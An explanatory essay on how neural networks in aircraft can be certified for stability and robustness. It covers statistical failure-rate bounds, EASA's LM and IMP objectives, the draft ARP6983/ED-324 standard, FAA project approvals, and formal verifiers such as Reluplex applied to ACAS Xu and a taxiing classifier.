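Waymo's taxis have one of the largest records of driverless operation. In its published analyses, the company reports fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. The arithmetic below uses an assumed record of 270 million driverless miles.

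A record of this size is strong evidence about fairly common events. An event that happens once in a million miles would appear about 270 times, which is enough to estimate its rate to within about 12%. For an event that has never happened, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of one in 90 million miles. If the cars averaged 20 miles an hour, they drove for 13.5 million hours, and the bound is $2.2\times10^{-7}$ per hour. That is roughly 220 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft. To lower the bound to that limit, the cars would have to drive 60 billion miles without the event.

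Even this bound applies only to the software and roads on which the record is based. Waymo updates its software, and a strict calculation for the newest version could use only the miles that version has driven. Conditions also change, for instance when the cars start driving in a new city or in snow. The record also covers complete cars, with several kinds of sensor and much other software, so it doesn't show how often a network misread a single camera frame.

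### The argument from brittleness

Levy and Perl write that no finite test set can guarantee how a neural network will behave across the unbounded range of real conditions. Applied to brittleness and failure rates, the argument has three steps:

1. A passed test supports a claim about untested inputs only if similar inputs produce similar results.
2. In a brittle network, nearly identical inputs can produce different results.
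3. Passed tests therefore cannot show that a brittle network meets a required failure rate.

The claim that testing must assume similar inputs give similar results is false if the tester draws the inputs at random. A pollster who interviews 1,000 randomly chosen voters does not have to assume that neighbours vote alike. Similarly, the $3/n$ bound holds for any fixed function, however erratic, because its derivation uses only the chance of failure on each draw. Levy and Perl's own remedy also relies on a finite random sample. A finite sample cannot guarantee the result for every input, but meeting a required failure rate doesn't take such a guarantee.

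Random sampling has two costs. One is that it reaches only about $1/n$. To claim a lower rate from the same sample, a tester has to assume something about the network, as a method called RoMA does when it fits a normal distribution to the network's scores. The other cost is that the draws have to match real use. Let $p_{\text{test}}$ be the failure rate under test conditions. Let $w$ be the largest factor by which any tested condition is more common in use than in the tests, and $u$ the share of use that falls in conditions the tests never include. Then

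$$p_{\text{use}}\le w\,p_{\text{test}}+u .$$

Suppose three billion simulated approaches have shown that $p_{\text{test}}$ is below $10^{-9}$. If some kind of haze is five times as common in reality as in the simulator, the bound rises to $5\times10^{-9}$. If the simulator leaves out a kind of glare that affects one real approach in a million, the bound is about $10^{-6}$, and further simulation cannot lower it. To claim a failure rate of one in a billion, the developer has to know how the detector behaves on all but one in a billion real approaches, or have separate evidence that it copes with the rest.

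Engineers usually choose their tests instead of drawing them at random, and similarity between neighbouring inputs then matters. For example, they load a wing beyond its expected maximum and infer that it will bear every smaller load. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that this reasoning fails for conventional software too, because a program's output can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs and there is often no equivalent of load. The flight computers in today's airliners were certified despite this lack of smoothness, so it does not by itself rule out certification.

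Conventional software has other evidence in its favour because people can read it. For example, a rule might brake if an obstacle is closer than 30 metres and the car is moving faster than 10 kilometres an hour. Three tests can produce both outcomes and show that each condition matters: one with both conditions true, and one for each condition with only that condition false. For level A software, DO-178C requires this kind of structural coverage, a measure of how much of the program's logic the tests have exercised. Full coverage doesn't prove that the rule is correct. If the programmer had typed 3 metres instead of 30, tests at 2 and 50 metres would still pass and cover everything, but a reviewer who compared the code with the requirement would see the mistake.

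Structural coverage shows almost nothing about a neural network. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that every input exercises all of a network's units to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. The program runs the same few instructions whether or not the picture shows a runway, and the weights determine its decision. A tester could instead record which units output zero and try to cover every combination, but 1,000 units have about $10^{301}$ combinations. Reviewing the weights does not help much either, since no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

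Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that good development practice is best seen as evidence that a program may contain no relevant fault. It is reasonable to hope for this in a short braking rule, but not in a neural network for runway detection that has already missed runways in its own test set.

Nearly identical inputs can produce different results, but this alone does not establish the failure rate. Where the decision boundary is flat, a network can have an error close to every picture and still fail on only one noisy copy in a billion. Measured rates for ordinary changes are much higher. DINOv2, for example, changed its label after 2.4% of realistic one-pixel shifts. A detector that missed runways at a similar rate would need the rest of the system to provide a great deal of protection against its errors.

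The conclusion is therefore right for a limit of one in a billion, but mostly because the test would take too long for any complex software, brittle or not. Developers of conventional software make up for the missing test hours with other evidence, such as a few well-chosen tests and a careful reading of the code. Brittleness makes the problem worse by removing that evidence.

Testing can support less demanding limits. Ten aircraft could fly 3,000 representative hours in a few months, and if the detector caused no system failure in that time, the test would support a rate of $10^{-3}$ per hour, however brittle the network is. Regulators have started with functions that have less demanding limits. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept no machine learning in components of level A or B. The FAA has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small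 neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function whose advice the crew can ignore.

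## What aviation authorities ask about stability and robustness

An authority needs to know what evidence to ask for, even for functions with modest limits. EASA therefore lists objectives that the applicant, the company seeking approval, has to meet. The latest final version is *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 02, which EASA published in March 2024. A Level 1 system assists a person, and a Level 2 system works with a person as a team. These levels are separate from the software levels A to E. The paper is not binding, but EASA can apply it to a particular project.

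For conventional software, the evidence runs from a written requirement to a line of code. For a neural network, it has to run from the requirement through the data and the training to the trained network, and then to the copy that runs in the aircraft. These are the objectives that bear most directly on brittleness:

| Stage | Objective | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | LM-02 | Set metrics and acceptable levels for stability and robustness |
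| Training | LM-07-SL | Provide evidence that the training process is reproducible |
| Training | LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm |
| Trained network | LM-12 | Verify stability across the whole ODD |
| Trained network | LM-13 | Verify robustness in adverse conditions |
| Move to the target computer | IMP-06 | Verify that the conversion has not harmed the network's properties |
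| Move to the target computer | IMP-07 | Assess the differences between the two computers |
| Target computer | IMP-08 | Measure performance again |
| Target computer | IMP-09 | Verify stability again |
| Target computer | IMP-10 | Verify robustness again |

The order matters. A stability test on the flight computer is weak evidence if the applicant chose the acceptable level after seeing the result.

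### Sensor noise and fog

EASA uses "stability" for behaviour under input fluctuations expected in operation, such as sensor noise or a slight change in exposure between two frames. It uses "robustness" for behaviour under adverse conditions, which include snow, fog, inputs from outside the operational design domain (ODD) and adversarial cases.

The correct output can also differ. A runway detector should still find the runway under ordinary sensor noise, but it should report "no runway" in fog so thick that the camera shows only grey. In that fog, the dangerous output is a high-confidence detection in the wrong place.

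Researchers use the words differently. What they call a certified robustness radius would be evidence of stability in EASA's sense if it were large enough to cover the camera's noise. A draft international standard on neural networks from ISO/IEC defines stability as output that does not change under specified perturbations. A detector that is consistently wrong could meet that definition, but it could not meet all of EASA's objectives, because the applicant also has to measure performance against correct labels.

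Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, write that a model given similar inputs "will respond consistently". This is usually true, and the stability objectives address the cases where it isn't.

### Evidence about training

Under LM-07-SL, EASA asks the applicant to choose a family of models complex enough to fit the data but not so complex that the result depends heavily on which examples were in the training set. The applicant can estimate this dependence by training several times on different parts of the data. LM-07-SL is about statistical reproducibility and does not require two training runs to give identical weights.

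EASA's LM-11 covers more sources of variation: replaced data points, added noise, labelling errors, random starting weights, the optimisation method and the tuning of settings. An applicant could retrain the runway detector with ten seeds, then with 1% of its labels deliberately wrong, and compare the results.

In a related objective, EASA measures a model's variance by the variance of its error on the training data. This can miss most of the change between retrained networks. Summers and Dinneen found that retrained networks can have nearly equal accuracy but give different answers on many pictures. The networks' certified robustness can also differ widely. Applicants should therefore compare retrained detectors frame by frame and measure the stability of each one, although EASA's text does not state this explicitly.

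### Tests of the trained network

For LM-12, the applicant tests the network's stability in normal conditions, at singular points, and in edge and corner cases, where one or several conditions are unusual. These tests have to cover the whole ODD. For average performance, EASA asks only that the tests cover all pairs of ODD parameters.

Suppose a company divides its ODD into four distances, four kinds of light, three sideways offsets, three roll angles and three levels of haze. That makes 432 combinations, but 16 well-chosen ones cover every pair of values. A detector that flickers only when long range, low sun, a steep bank and light haze occur together could easily pass all 16.

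LM-13 adds a deliberate search for errors. EASA describes adversarial test cases as ones that do not follow from the requirements but may affect the expected behaviour. It suggests that applicants find them with optimisation tools, add them to the data and retrain the network. It also calls formal methods promising for this objective but notes that they seem limited to local evaluations. In practice, a proof would cover small changes to one frame rather than every frame in the ODD.

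An applicant who retrains a network on adversarial cases must plan for more work, because the earlier stability results do not carry over to the retrained network. EASA warns that going back to an earlier step in this way may invalidate the test data, in which case the applicant needs a new, independent set. The parts of LM-13 can also conflict. Ford and colleagues found that training a network to resist attacks can make it perform worse in fog, and a single average over fog and adversarial cases could hide that loss.

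### How stable is stable enough?

EASA gives no figure for acceptable levels of stability and robustness. Under LM-02, the applicant defines and documents these levels, which EASA expects to depend on the use. For stability, EASA adds that the size of the perturbations should be representative of the ODD.

A company might do this for a runway detector as follows, with invented numbers. Its engineers first fly with the camera and find that noise changes pixel values by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, and that exposure varies by up to 5% between neighbouring frames. As their metric, they take the frames in which the detector finds the runway and measure the share in which a random perturbation of this size makes it miss. They propose that this share must be below 0.1% in every part of the ODD, with 95% confidence.

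An approach of 900 frames would then lose about one frame on average. Another company might propose 2%, or 18 frames per approach, and argue that its tracking software can fill the gaps. EASA would have to judge either figure by whether the rest of the system can cope with that many misses, including consecutive misses, which the metric does not count separately.

The words "in every part of the ODD" are important in this proposal because an average can hide losses in rare conditions. If only 1% of the test frames contain haze, a detector that loses no frames in clear air and 10% in haze has an average loss of 0.1%. The choice of perturbations matters as much as the limit. If the engineers measured the noise of a new camera on a cool morning, the test is weak evidence of how the detector will perform with an old camera on a hot afternoon.

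The confidence requirement determines how many tests are needed. To support a limit of 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 independent frames without a loss, or 10,000 with at most four losses. To be independent, each frame should come from a different approach. Covering all 432 combinations of conditions would therefore take at least 1.3 million approaches, nearly all of which would have to be simulated.

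*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a project that has already written its requirements in this style. The developers of the network, which estimates a helicopter's weight, specify stability and robustness as thresholds on metrics, with confidence intervals that they check by bootstrapping. This means they repeatedly draw samples from their own test results, allowing repeats, and see how much the metric varies.

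The basic form of this method works poorly for rare events. If no frame in the test was lost, no resampled set contains a loss either, so the interval has zero width however small the test was. In that case, the $3/n$ rule from the previous section gives a valid upper limit.

### The copy that flies

The IMP objectives cover what EASA calls the inference model, the version of the network that runs on the target computer. Before converting the trained network into this version, the applicant sets tolerances for how far the outputs of the two may differ. Under IMP-06, the applicant then shows that the conversion has not harmed the properties fixed in advance. EASA expects this to require specific techniques such as formal methods.

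A brittle detector can pass a test that only sets a tolerance on scores. If the tolerance is 0.01 and the detection threshold is 0.5, a frame that scores 0.503 on the training computer and 0.498 on the flight computer is within tolerance, but the runway is detected only on the training computer. The company should count changed detections as well as changed scores.

For IMP-07, the applicant analyses differences such as those between mathematical libraries. EASA waives this analysis if the applicant verifies all the network's properties on the target computer. Verifying on the target is safer, given how much accuracy the detector lost to small software differences in the *SysNoise* experiments. EASA also warns that existing hardware guidance does not account for peculiarities of graphics processors, such as pipelines that may be non-deterministic.

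Under IMP-09, the applicant repeats the stability tests of LM-12 on the target computer. Under IMP-10, the applicant repeats the robustness tests, but EASA lists only edge and corner cases, such as bad weather, and inputs from outside the ODD. The list omits the adversarial cases of LM-13. Rounding differences are especially likely to matter in those cases, so an applicant would do well to replay them on the target computer too, which would take very little extra work.

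These objectives also determine how much work a later change requires. If the company moves an unchanged network to a new flight computer, it has to go through the IMP objectives again but can keep its evidence about training. If it wants approval for another airport, EASA also expects new evidence for most of the training objectives, including LM-11, LM-12 and LM-13.

### Where the European rules stand

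EASA is turning this guidance into rules in two steps. The first was NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment, which is a draft published for comment. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The consultation ran for three months, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale (*Navigating the Runway*) that a second proposal would link this general framework to the existing aviation rules. The requirements would only then become part of the rules for particular kinds of aircraft and equipment.

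Issue 03 of the Concept Paper is also still a proposal. EASA (2026) asked for comments by 12 August 2026 and described Issue 03 as the last Concept Paper planned under its current roadmap. The issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error; symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge; and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present.

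In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says the two proposals were published on 10 November 2025 and 3 June 2026. It also suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants, including whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the applicant verified that the model generalises and is robust. The list contains no thresholds. During EASA's AI conference in Cologne that month, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving toward requirements for specific domains.

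The AI Act affects aircraft indirectly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust and to perform consistently throughout their life, but it sets no numerical thresholds. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that EASA's rules take such requirements into account. For other sectors, the details will come from a European standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, which was still in development in December 2025, according to Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA, 2025).

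### An industry standard that keeps slipping

Applicants also need an agreed way of meeting the objectives. A joint committee of the standards organisations SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, has been writing a standard for this since 2019, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) expects authorities to recognise it as a means of compliance, so that a company that follows it would satisfy the coming rules. The process is W-shaped, with one V for designing and validating the network and a second for implementing it and verifying it on the target hardware. EASA's LM and IMP objectives divide the work in much the same way.

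The standard has not been published yet. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA in August 2025, gave June 2026 as the target. By the time of that presentation, a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments and a public consultation had just opened. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A companion report on use cases is planned for June 2027, so companies may have to apply the standard for some months without worked examples.

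According to the 2025 presentation, the first issue will cover software only up to level C, the level for functions whose failure would be major but not hazardous or catastrophic, and only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. SAE International and EUROCAE also left information security out of its scope, so they mostly leave deliberate disturbance of camera pictures to other documents.

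### American and military guidance

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. A company proposes a function, and the company and the FAA record in an issue paper how to show compliance. For its network that recommends cruising altitudes, Collins Aerospace submitted a description of the design and the ODD, an account of the training data and procedure, and test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the choice of a low-risk function was intentional, because it let both sides work out the new kinds of evidence without much danger.

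The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out seven principles, which Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise. They include working within existing safety processes, starting with less critical functions and relying on industry standards. None of them addresses small input changes. The closest to repeatability is the distinction between "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. If a network is still learning, a repeated test might not test the same network. The FAA will begin with fixed networks, and EASA does not accept learning in service.

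The FAA can learn from real cases by approving projects one at a time, but an agreement about an altitude adviser offers little guidance on how stable a runway detector must be. That question was still open in June 2026, when a US report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), reviewed verification methods and described uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence, though its research had ended in September 2024.

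In its guidance on trustworthy AI, the European Defence Agency warns that military developers typically train and test models on only a few curated data sets, in isolation from the larger systems that will contain them. This criticism is mainly about whether tests represent real use, but it also matters for brittleness, because a curated set of clean pictures may contain none of the variation that makes a network's output flip. The agency proposes a ten-step process for development and verification.

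### Process evidence or a failure limit

Should an authority accept a network based on a disciplined process and stability tests, or should the applicant also have to show that the network fails less often than a stated limit?

The case for process evidence starts from how aviation treats other software. Programs get an assurance level rather than a failure rate, and the draft standard extends this to networks. SAE International and EUROCAE write that a deployed model is software and is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". Only the supporting hardware, such as sensors and processors, has random failures. This fits a fixed network, which is deterministic on a controlled computer. On their committee's page, however, EUROCAE describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Supporters of process evidence can add that nobody could test a network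 against the one-in-a-billion requirement.

The word "correct" is a problem here because, on the same page of the presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE call safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A detector that finds the runway in 99% of test frames passes a threshold of 98% but is wrong on one frame in a hundred. With conventional software, a developer corrects a known error or explains why it is harmless. An authority that accepts this detector has accepted an error rate. I think the useful debate is therefore about how the acceptable error rate was set, and whether anyone has connected it to the harm that the aircraft can tolerate.

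EASA already asks for some numbers. Under LM-04, the applicant has to provide a generalisation bound, a limit on the gap between the error measured in development and the error in operation. EASA gives a classic formula for it:

$$\text{gap}<\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and $d$ measures how complex the family of models is. If $d$ is one million and there are a million training pictures, the gap could be as large as 0.83, which makes the bound useless. Lowering that limit to 0.01 would take about 124 billion pictures. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless there is an unreasonable amount of data, and points to bounds from a large separate test set instead. Even a tight bound would only limit the average error and would not show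 how the misses are distributed.

A limit on detector errors derived from the aircraft's safety requirements can be much easier to meet than the one-in-a-billion requirement. If misleading runway guidance were a major failure, limited to one in 100,000 approaches, and an independent monitor caught 999 of every 1,000 serious detector errors, the detector could make such an error once in 100 approaches. A test of 300 representative approaches without one would support that rate with 95% confidence. Showing that the monitor is as good as claimed would be harder, because it would have to catch about 3,000 detector errors without missing any. Although the monitor allows a higher detector error rate, EASA does not lower a network's assurance level just because it is one part of a larger system, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues.

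A number still can't replace the process, because the 300 approaches count only if they represent real use. The evidence for that comes from the definition of the ODD, the checks on the data and the tests on the target computer. Stability tests can't replace the number either. Because a steady miss doesn't count as a flip, a detector could pass the 0.1% limit on frames lost to noise and still miss the runway for several seconds in a certain kind of glare.

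For functions at levels C and D, it seems reasonable to ask for both a numerical demonstration and process evidence, with the acceptable level of stability derived from the failure limit rather than chosen because the network already meets it. For levels A and B, testing alone cannot provide the numerical demonstration, and process evidence for neural networks has no service record to support it. EASA does not accept networks at those levels for now, and the draft standard goes no higher than level C. These limits are consistent with both sides of the argument.

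## Proofs and sampling bounds for aviation networks

An applicant can test a network's stability on a sample of perturbations, or use formal verification to try to prove that no perturbation in a stated set makes the output wrong. Lipschitz certificates are a fast form of formal verification, but they give useful radii only for networks trained to support them. General verifiers analyze ordinary networks neuron by neuron. They can also prove properties other than a stable label, for instance that a collision-avoidance network never outputs "clear" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course.

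### A proof for two neurons

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, explain their verifier with a network that has one input, two hidden neurons and one output. The hidden neurons are ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero:

$$h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,-x),\qquad y=h_1+h_2 .$$

For any $x$, at most one of the two neurons is above zero, so $y$ is simply $x$ without its sign. Suppose $x$ is an aircraft's position across the runway, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and $y$ is the network's estimate of the distance from the centreline. An engineer wants to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. A verifier could proceed like this:

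1. Write down the input range, the network's equations and the opposite of the desired property, $y>1.5$. If no $x$ satisfies all of these at once, the property holds.
2. Bound each neuron. Both $x$ and $-x$ lie between −1 and 1, so each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 1 and their sum between 0 and 2. This does not rule out a value above 1.5.
3. Split the undecided case in two. If $x$ is zero or more, then $h_1=x$, $h_2=0$ and $y=x$, which is at most 1. If $x$ is zero or less, then $h_1=0$, $h_2=-x$ and $y=-x$, which is also at most 1.
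4. Neither half contains a $y$ above 1.5, so the property holds for every $x$ in the range.

If the engineer had asked for a proof that $y$ never exceeds 0.8, the verifier would have returned a counterexample from the first half, $x=0.9$, which gives $y=0.9$.

The bounds in step 2 were too loose because they allowed both neurons to reach 1 at once. Many verifiers therefore bound a neuron with a sloping line instead of a constant. A ReLU whose input $z$ lies between −1 and 1 never exceeds $(z+1)/2$. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

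$$y\le\frac{x+1}{2}+\frac{-x+1}{2}=1,$$

which proves the property without a split. In larger networks the lines leave gaps, and verifiers still have to split some neurons.

Reluplex puts off splitting in a different way. It assigns a value to every neuron, lets some values temporarily break the ReLU rule, and repairs them one by one. It splits a neuron only when five repairs have not settled it. In tests by Katz and colleagues, splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

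### Why the cost can explode

Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of "on" and "off", or about $2\times10^{90}$. Good bounds eliminate most of them in practice, but Katz and colleagues proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is easy to check, but nobody knows a fast method for solving the problem, and such a method would also give a fast way to solve every other problem with easily checked solutions.

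Their proof turns a well-known logic puzzle into a neural network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the values of the three parts of a condition. A ReLU can then compute

$$1-\max\big(0,\,1-(a+b+c)\big),$$

which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. For "not C", the network first subtracts the value of C from 1. With $n$ conditions, the sum of these outputs reaches $n$ exactly when all the conditions hold. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the sum can reach $n$ would solve every such puzzle quickly. (The full proof adds a few neurons that force the inputs close to 0 or 1.)

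This result is about the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. It still points to a practical difference between the two possible verdicts. An assessor can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. When a verifier reports that no counterexample exists, the assessor has to trust the verifier unless it also writes a proof that a second program can check. Katz and colleagues left such proofs for future work.

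### What current verifiers attempt

Researchers compare verifiers at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools on 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines sloping bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. Second place went to vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. A correct verdict earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150.

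The table gives the size of some of the benchmarks. The last column is each benchmark's total allowed time divided by its number of problems.

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs | Problems | Time allowed per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 2 minutes |
| Vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 2 minutes |
| CIFAR-100 classifier | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 2 minutes |
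| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 6 | 1 hour |
| VGG16 photograph classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 20 minutes |

The participants vote on which benchmarks go into the main track, so the list shows which problems developers consider worth attempting, though the tools may not solve all of them. Even so, Levy and Perl are too pessimistic when they write that formal verification is intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. The number of weights is also a poor guide to difficulty, because a verifier may handle a large network if the input can change only slightly and fail on a small one if the input can vary widely. However, a colour frame of 1024 by 1024 pixels has 3.1 million values, more than twice as many as any input in the table.

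### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

Reluplex had its first serious test on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding other aircraft. The ACAS Xu developers had planned to use a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, but worried about its size because certified aircraft computers have little memory. An experimental version replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. The networks score five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

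Engineers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues wanted statements that covered every encounter of a given kind, so they wrote down ten properties. The next table groups them.

| Property | Tests | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided | Computing time for decided tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower: "clear" keeps a good score | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 hours |
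| Similar situation: "clear" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead, within set ranges of distance and speed: the advice is never "clear" (two properties) | 84 | 84 | 0 | 0 | 11 hours |
| Six properties of a single network each | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 100 hours |

Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 statements, about three quarters. The 35 counterexamples in the second row were harmless because the property itself was wrong. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may rate "clear" worst even when the intruder is far away, which the researchers judged acceptable. The other counterexample was a real fault, an input on which one network contradicted the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

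These proofs cover ranges of distances, angles and speeds, not just small changes to a single input. They can because each of the five input variables has a plain meaning. Nobody can write down the ranges of pixel values that make up "all pictures of a runway", so proofs about camera networks usually start from individual pictures.

Katz and colleagues also tried proofs of that kind on one ACAS Xu network. At one input, they proved in six seconds that changing the five input values by up to 0.01 each would not alter the advice. For changes of up to 0.1, the same proof took four hours, about 2,400 times as long.

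Even if all these statements are true, the two aircraft could still collide. Suppose a network alternates every second between advising a left turn and a right turn. It never reports "clear", so it has the property in the third row of the table, but the aircraft flies roughly straight towards the intruder. To exclude this, engineers have to analyse the network together with the movement of both aircraft, because each piece of advice changes the next input. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their proofs with earlier work on regions of the sky from which a collision is impossible. Some tools, including one from the Technical University of Munich that came sixth in the 2026 competition, can analyse such closed loops.

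### Noise, brightness and contrast on the taxiway

Airbus has provided a harder case, a prototype camera network that tells pilots what is in front of a taxiing aircraft. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, describe a network with about 8,000 ReLUs that sorts grey pictures of 32 by 32 pixels into aircraft, vehicles, people and none of these. It labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test pictures correctly, or 85.3%. For these correct pictures, the researchers asked a verifier called Marabou whether three kinds of change could make the label wrong:

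- noise, which changes every pixel separately by at most a set amount
- brightness, which adds the same amount to every pixel
- contrast, which stretches or shrinks all differences from an average grey by the same factor

Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The verifier could run for up to six and a quarter hours on a single question and up to 80 hours on a picture. The noise and brightness results cover the 1,097 pictures that stayed within the time limit.

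| Change allowed | Proved stable | Counterexample found | Undecided | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise up to 0.05 | 21% | 30% | 49% | 5 minutes |
| Noise up to 0.1 | 1% | 76% | 23% | 31 minutes |
| Brightness up to 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 80 seconds |
| Brightness up to 0.5 | 87% | 13% | 0% | 84 seconds |
| Contrast up to 10% | 96% | 4% | 0% | 19 seconds |
| Contrast up to 50% | 73% | 27% | 0% | 29 seconds |

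Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. They find this somewhat reassuring, because engineers can reduce a camera's noise but cannot control the light outside.

The comparison is uneven because a brightness change has one adjustable number, while a noise change has 1,024 and the verifier searches for the worst combination of them. The allowed noise changes also include every brightness change of up to 0.05. The noise results therefore describe worst-case perturbations, not how often random sensor noise would cause an error. The smallest noise level tested was also fairly large, at about 13 of the 255 steps.

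The brightness encoding is useful beyond this network. It adds one extra input, connected to every pixel with a weight of 1, and keeps the original picture fixed, so the verifier searches one range of values instead of 1,024. Contrast works similarly, but each picture needs its own modified network because the contrast factor multiplies the pixel values. Engineers could encode other changes with a few adjustable numbers in the same way, if the verifier can handle the equations.

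The researchers also saved time by carefully choosing the order of their checks, which let them skip nearly 60% of the verifier runs. If a label stays the same under all noise up to 0.1, it also stays the same under all noise up to 0.05, and a counterexample at 0.05 is still a counterexample at 0.1.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof about a taxiing picture covers only the chosen changes to that picture, which almost certainly don't include a frame from tomorrow's flight. The aircraft could in principle verify each new frame as it arrives, but a brightness proof takes about 80 seconds, and a camera taking six frames a second would produce about 480 frames in that time. Katz and colleagues also described a proof for all inputs at once, in which the verifier compares two copies of the network on any two inputs that are close together. This doubles the number of neurons and removes the restriction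 to a small region, and they managed it only for small networks.

If the test pictures were a random sample of those seen in real use, the 87% proved stable under brightness changes would suggest that between 85% and 89% of new, correctly labelled pictures are equally stable. This range is a statistical estimate, even though each result behind it is a proof.

The set of allowed changes must also match the changes that occur in flight. A network with a proof for every uniform brightness change up to 0.5 could still fail when a low sun brightens only the left half of the picture. A verifier cannot detect this gap, because it checks only the changes that the engineer specified.

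Rounding creates a more technical gap. Most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the flight computer rounds after every operation, and the verifier's own calculations are usually rounded too. If a verifier proves that the right label always leads by at least 0.00001, but rounding on the flight computer can shift a score by 0.0001, the label could still change. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic was at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and reset the calculation when it exceeded 0.000001, but acknowledged that this does not guarantee a correct verdict.

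The organisers of the verification competition have had the same problem. Earlier rules accepted a counterexample that missed the stated input conditions by a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove the exact property while another found a counterexample just outside the conditions, and both would count as correct. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues required every counterexample to meet the input conditions exactly, and they recomputed its output with fixed software. If the output was within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that found it still got its points, but the result did not count against a tool that had reported a proof. The organisers concede that a verdict very close to the boundary can still depend on the computer that runs the network.

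An engineer can close much of this gap by proving that the right label leads by a large enough margin to absorb rounding errors. If rounding can shift each score by at most 0.0001, the right label must always lead by more than 0.0002. The engineer also needs a reliable limit on the rounding error for the actual flight computer. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, takes rounding into account when it runs on an ordinary processor.

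Verifiers are also programs, and they contain bugs. One 2026 entrant, Agate, returned invalid counterexamples because of a last-minute bug. Another, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when a thorough search finds no violation, a method its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound". An authority given a list of "proved" properties should therefore ask what "proved" means for that verifier and have the work repeated with a second tool.

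### RoMA estimates a probability for one picture

A verifier looks for a single bad perturbation, but an operator may care more about how common bad perturbations are. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, estimate this from a network's outputs alone, without access to its weights. RoMA stands for Robustness Measurement and Assessment, and it works on one picture at a time:

1. Make random copies of the picture, for instance 1,000, in which each pixel value differs from the original by at most 0.04.
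2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest confidence score that it gives to any wrong label.
3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
4. If they do not, apply a standard mathematical transformation (Box-Cox), which raises each score to a suitable power, and test again. If the scores still fail the test, stop without a result.
5. Calculate the average and standard deviation of the scores, and read off the bell curve how often a wrong label would score above a set threshold, such as 0.6.

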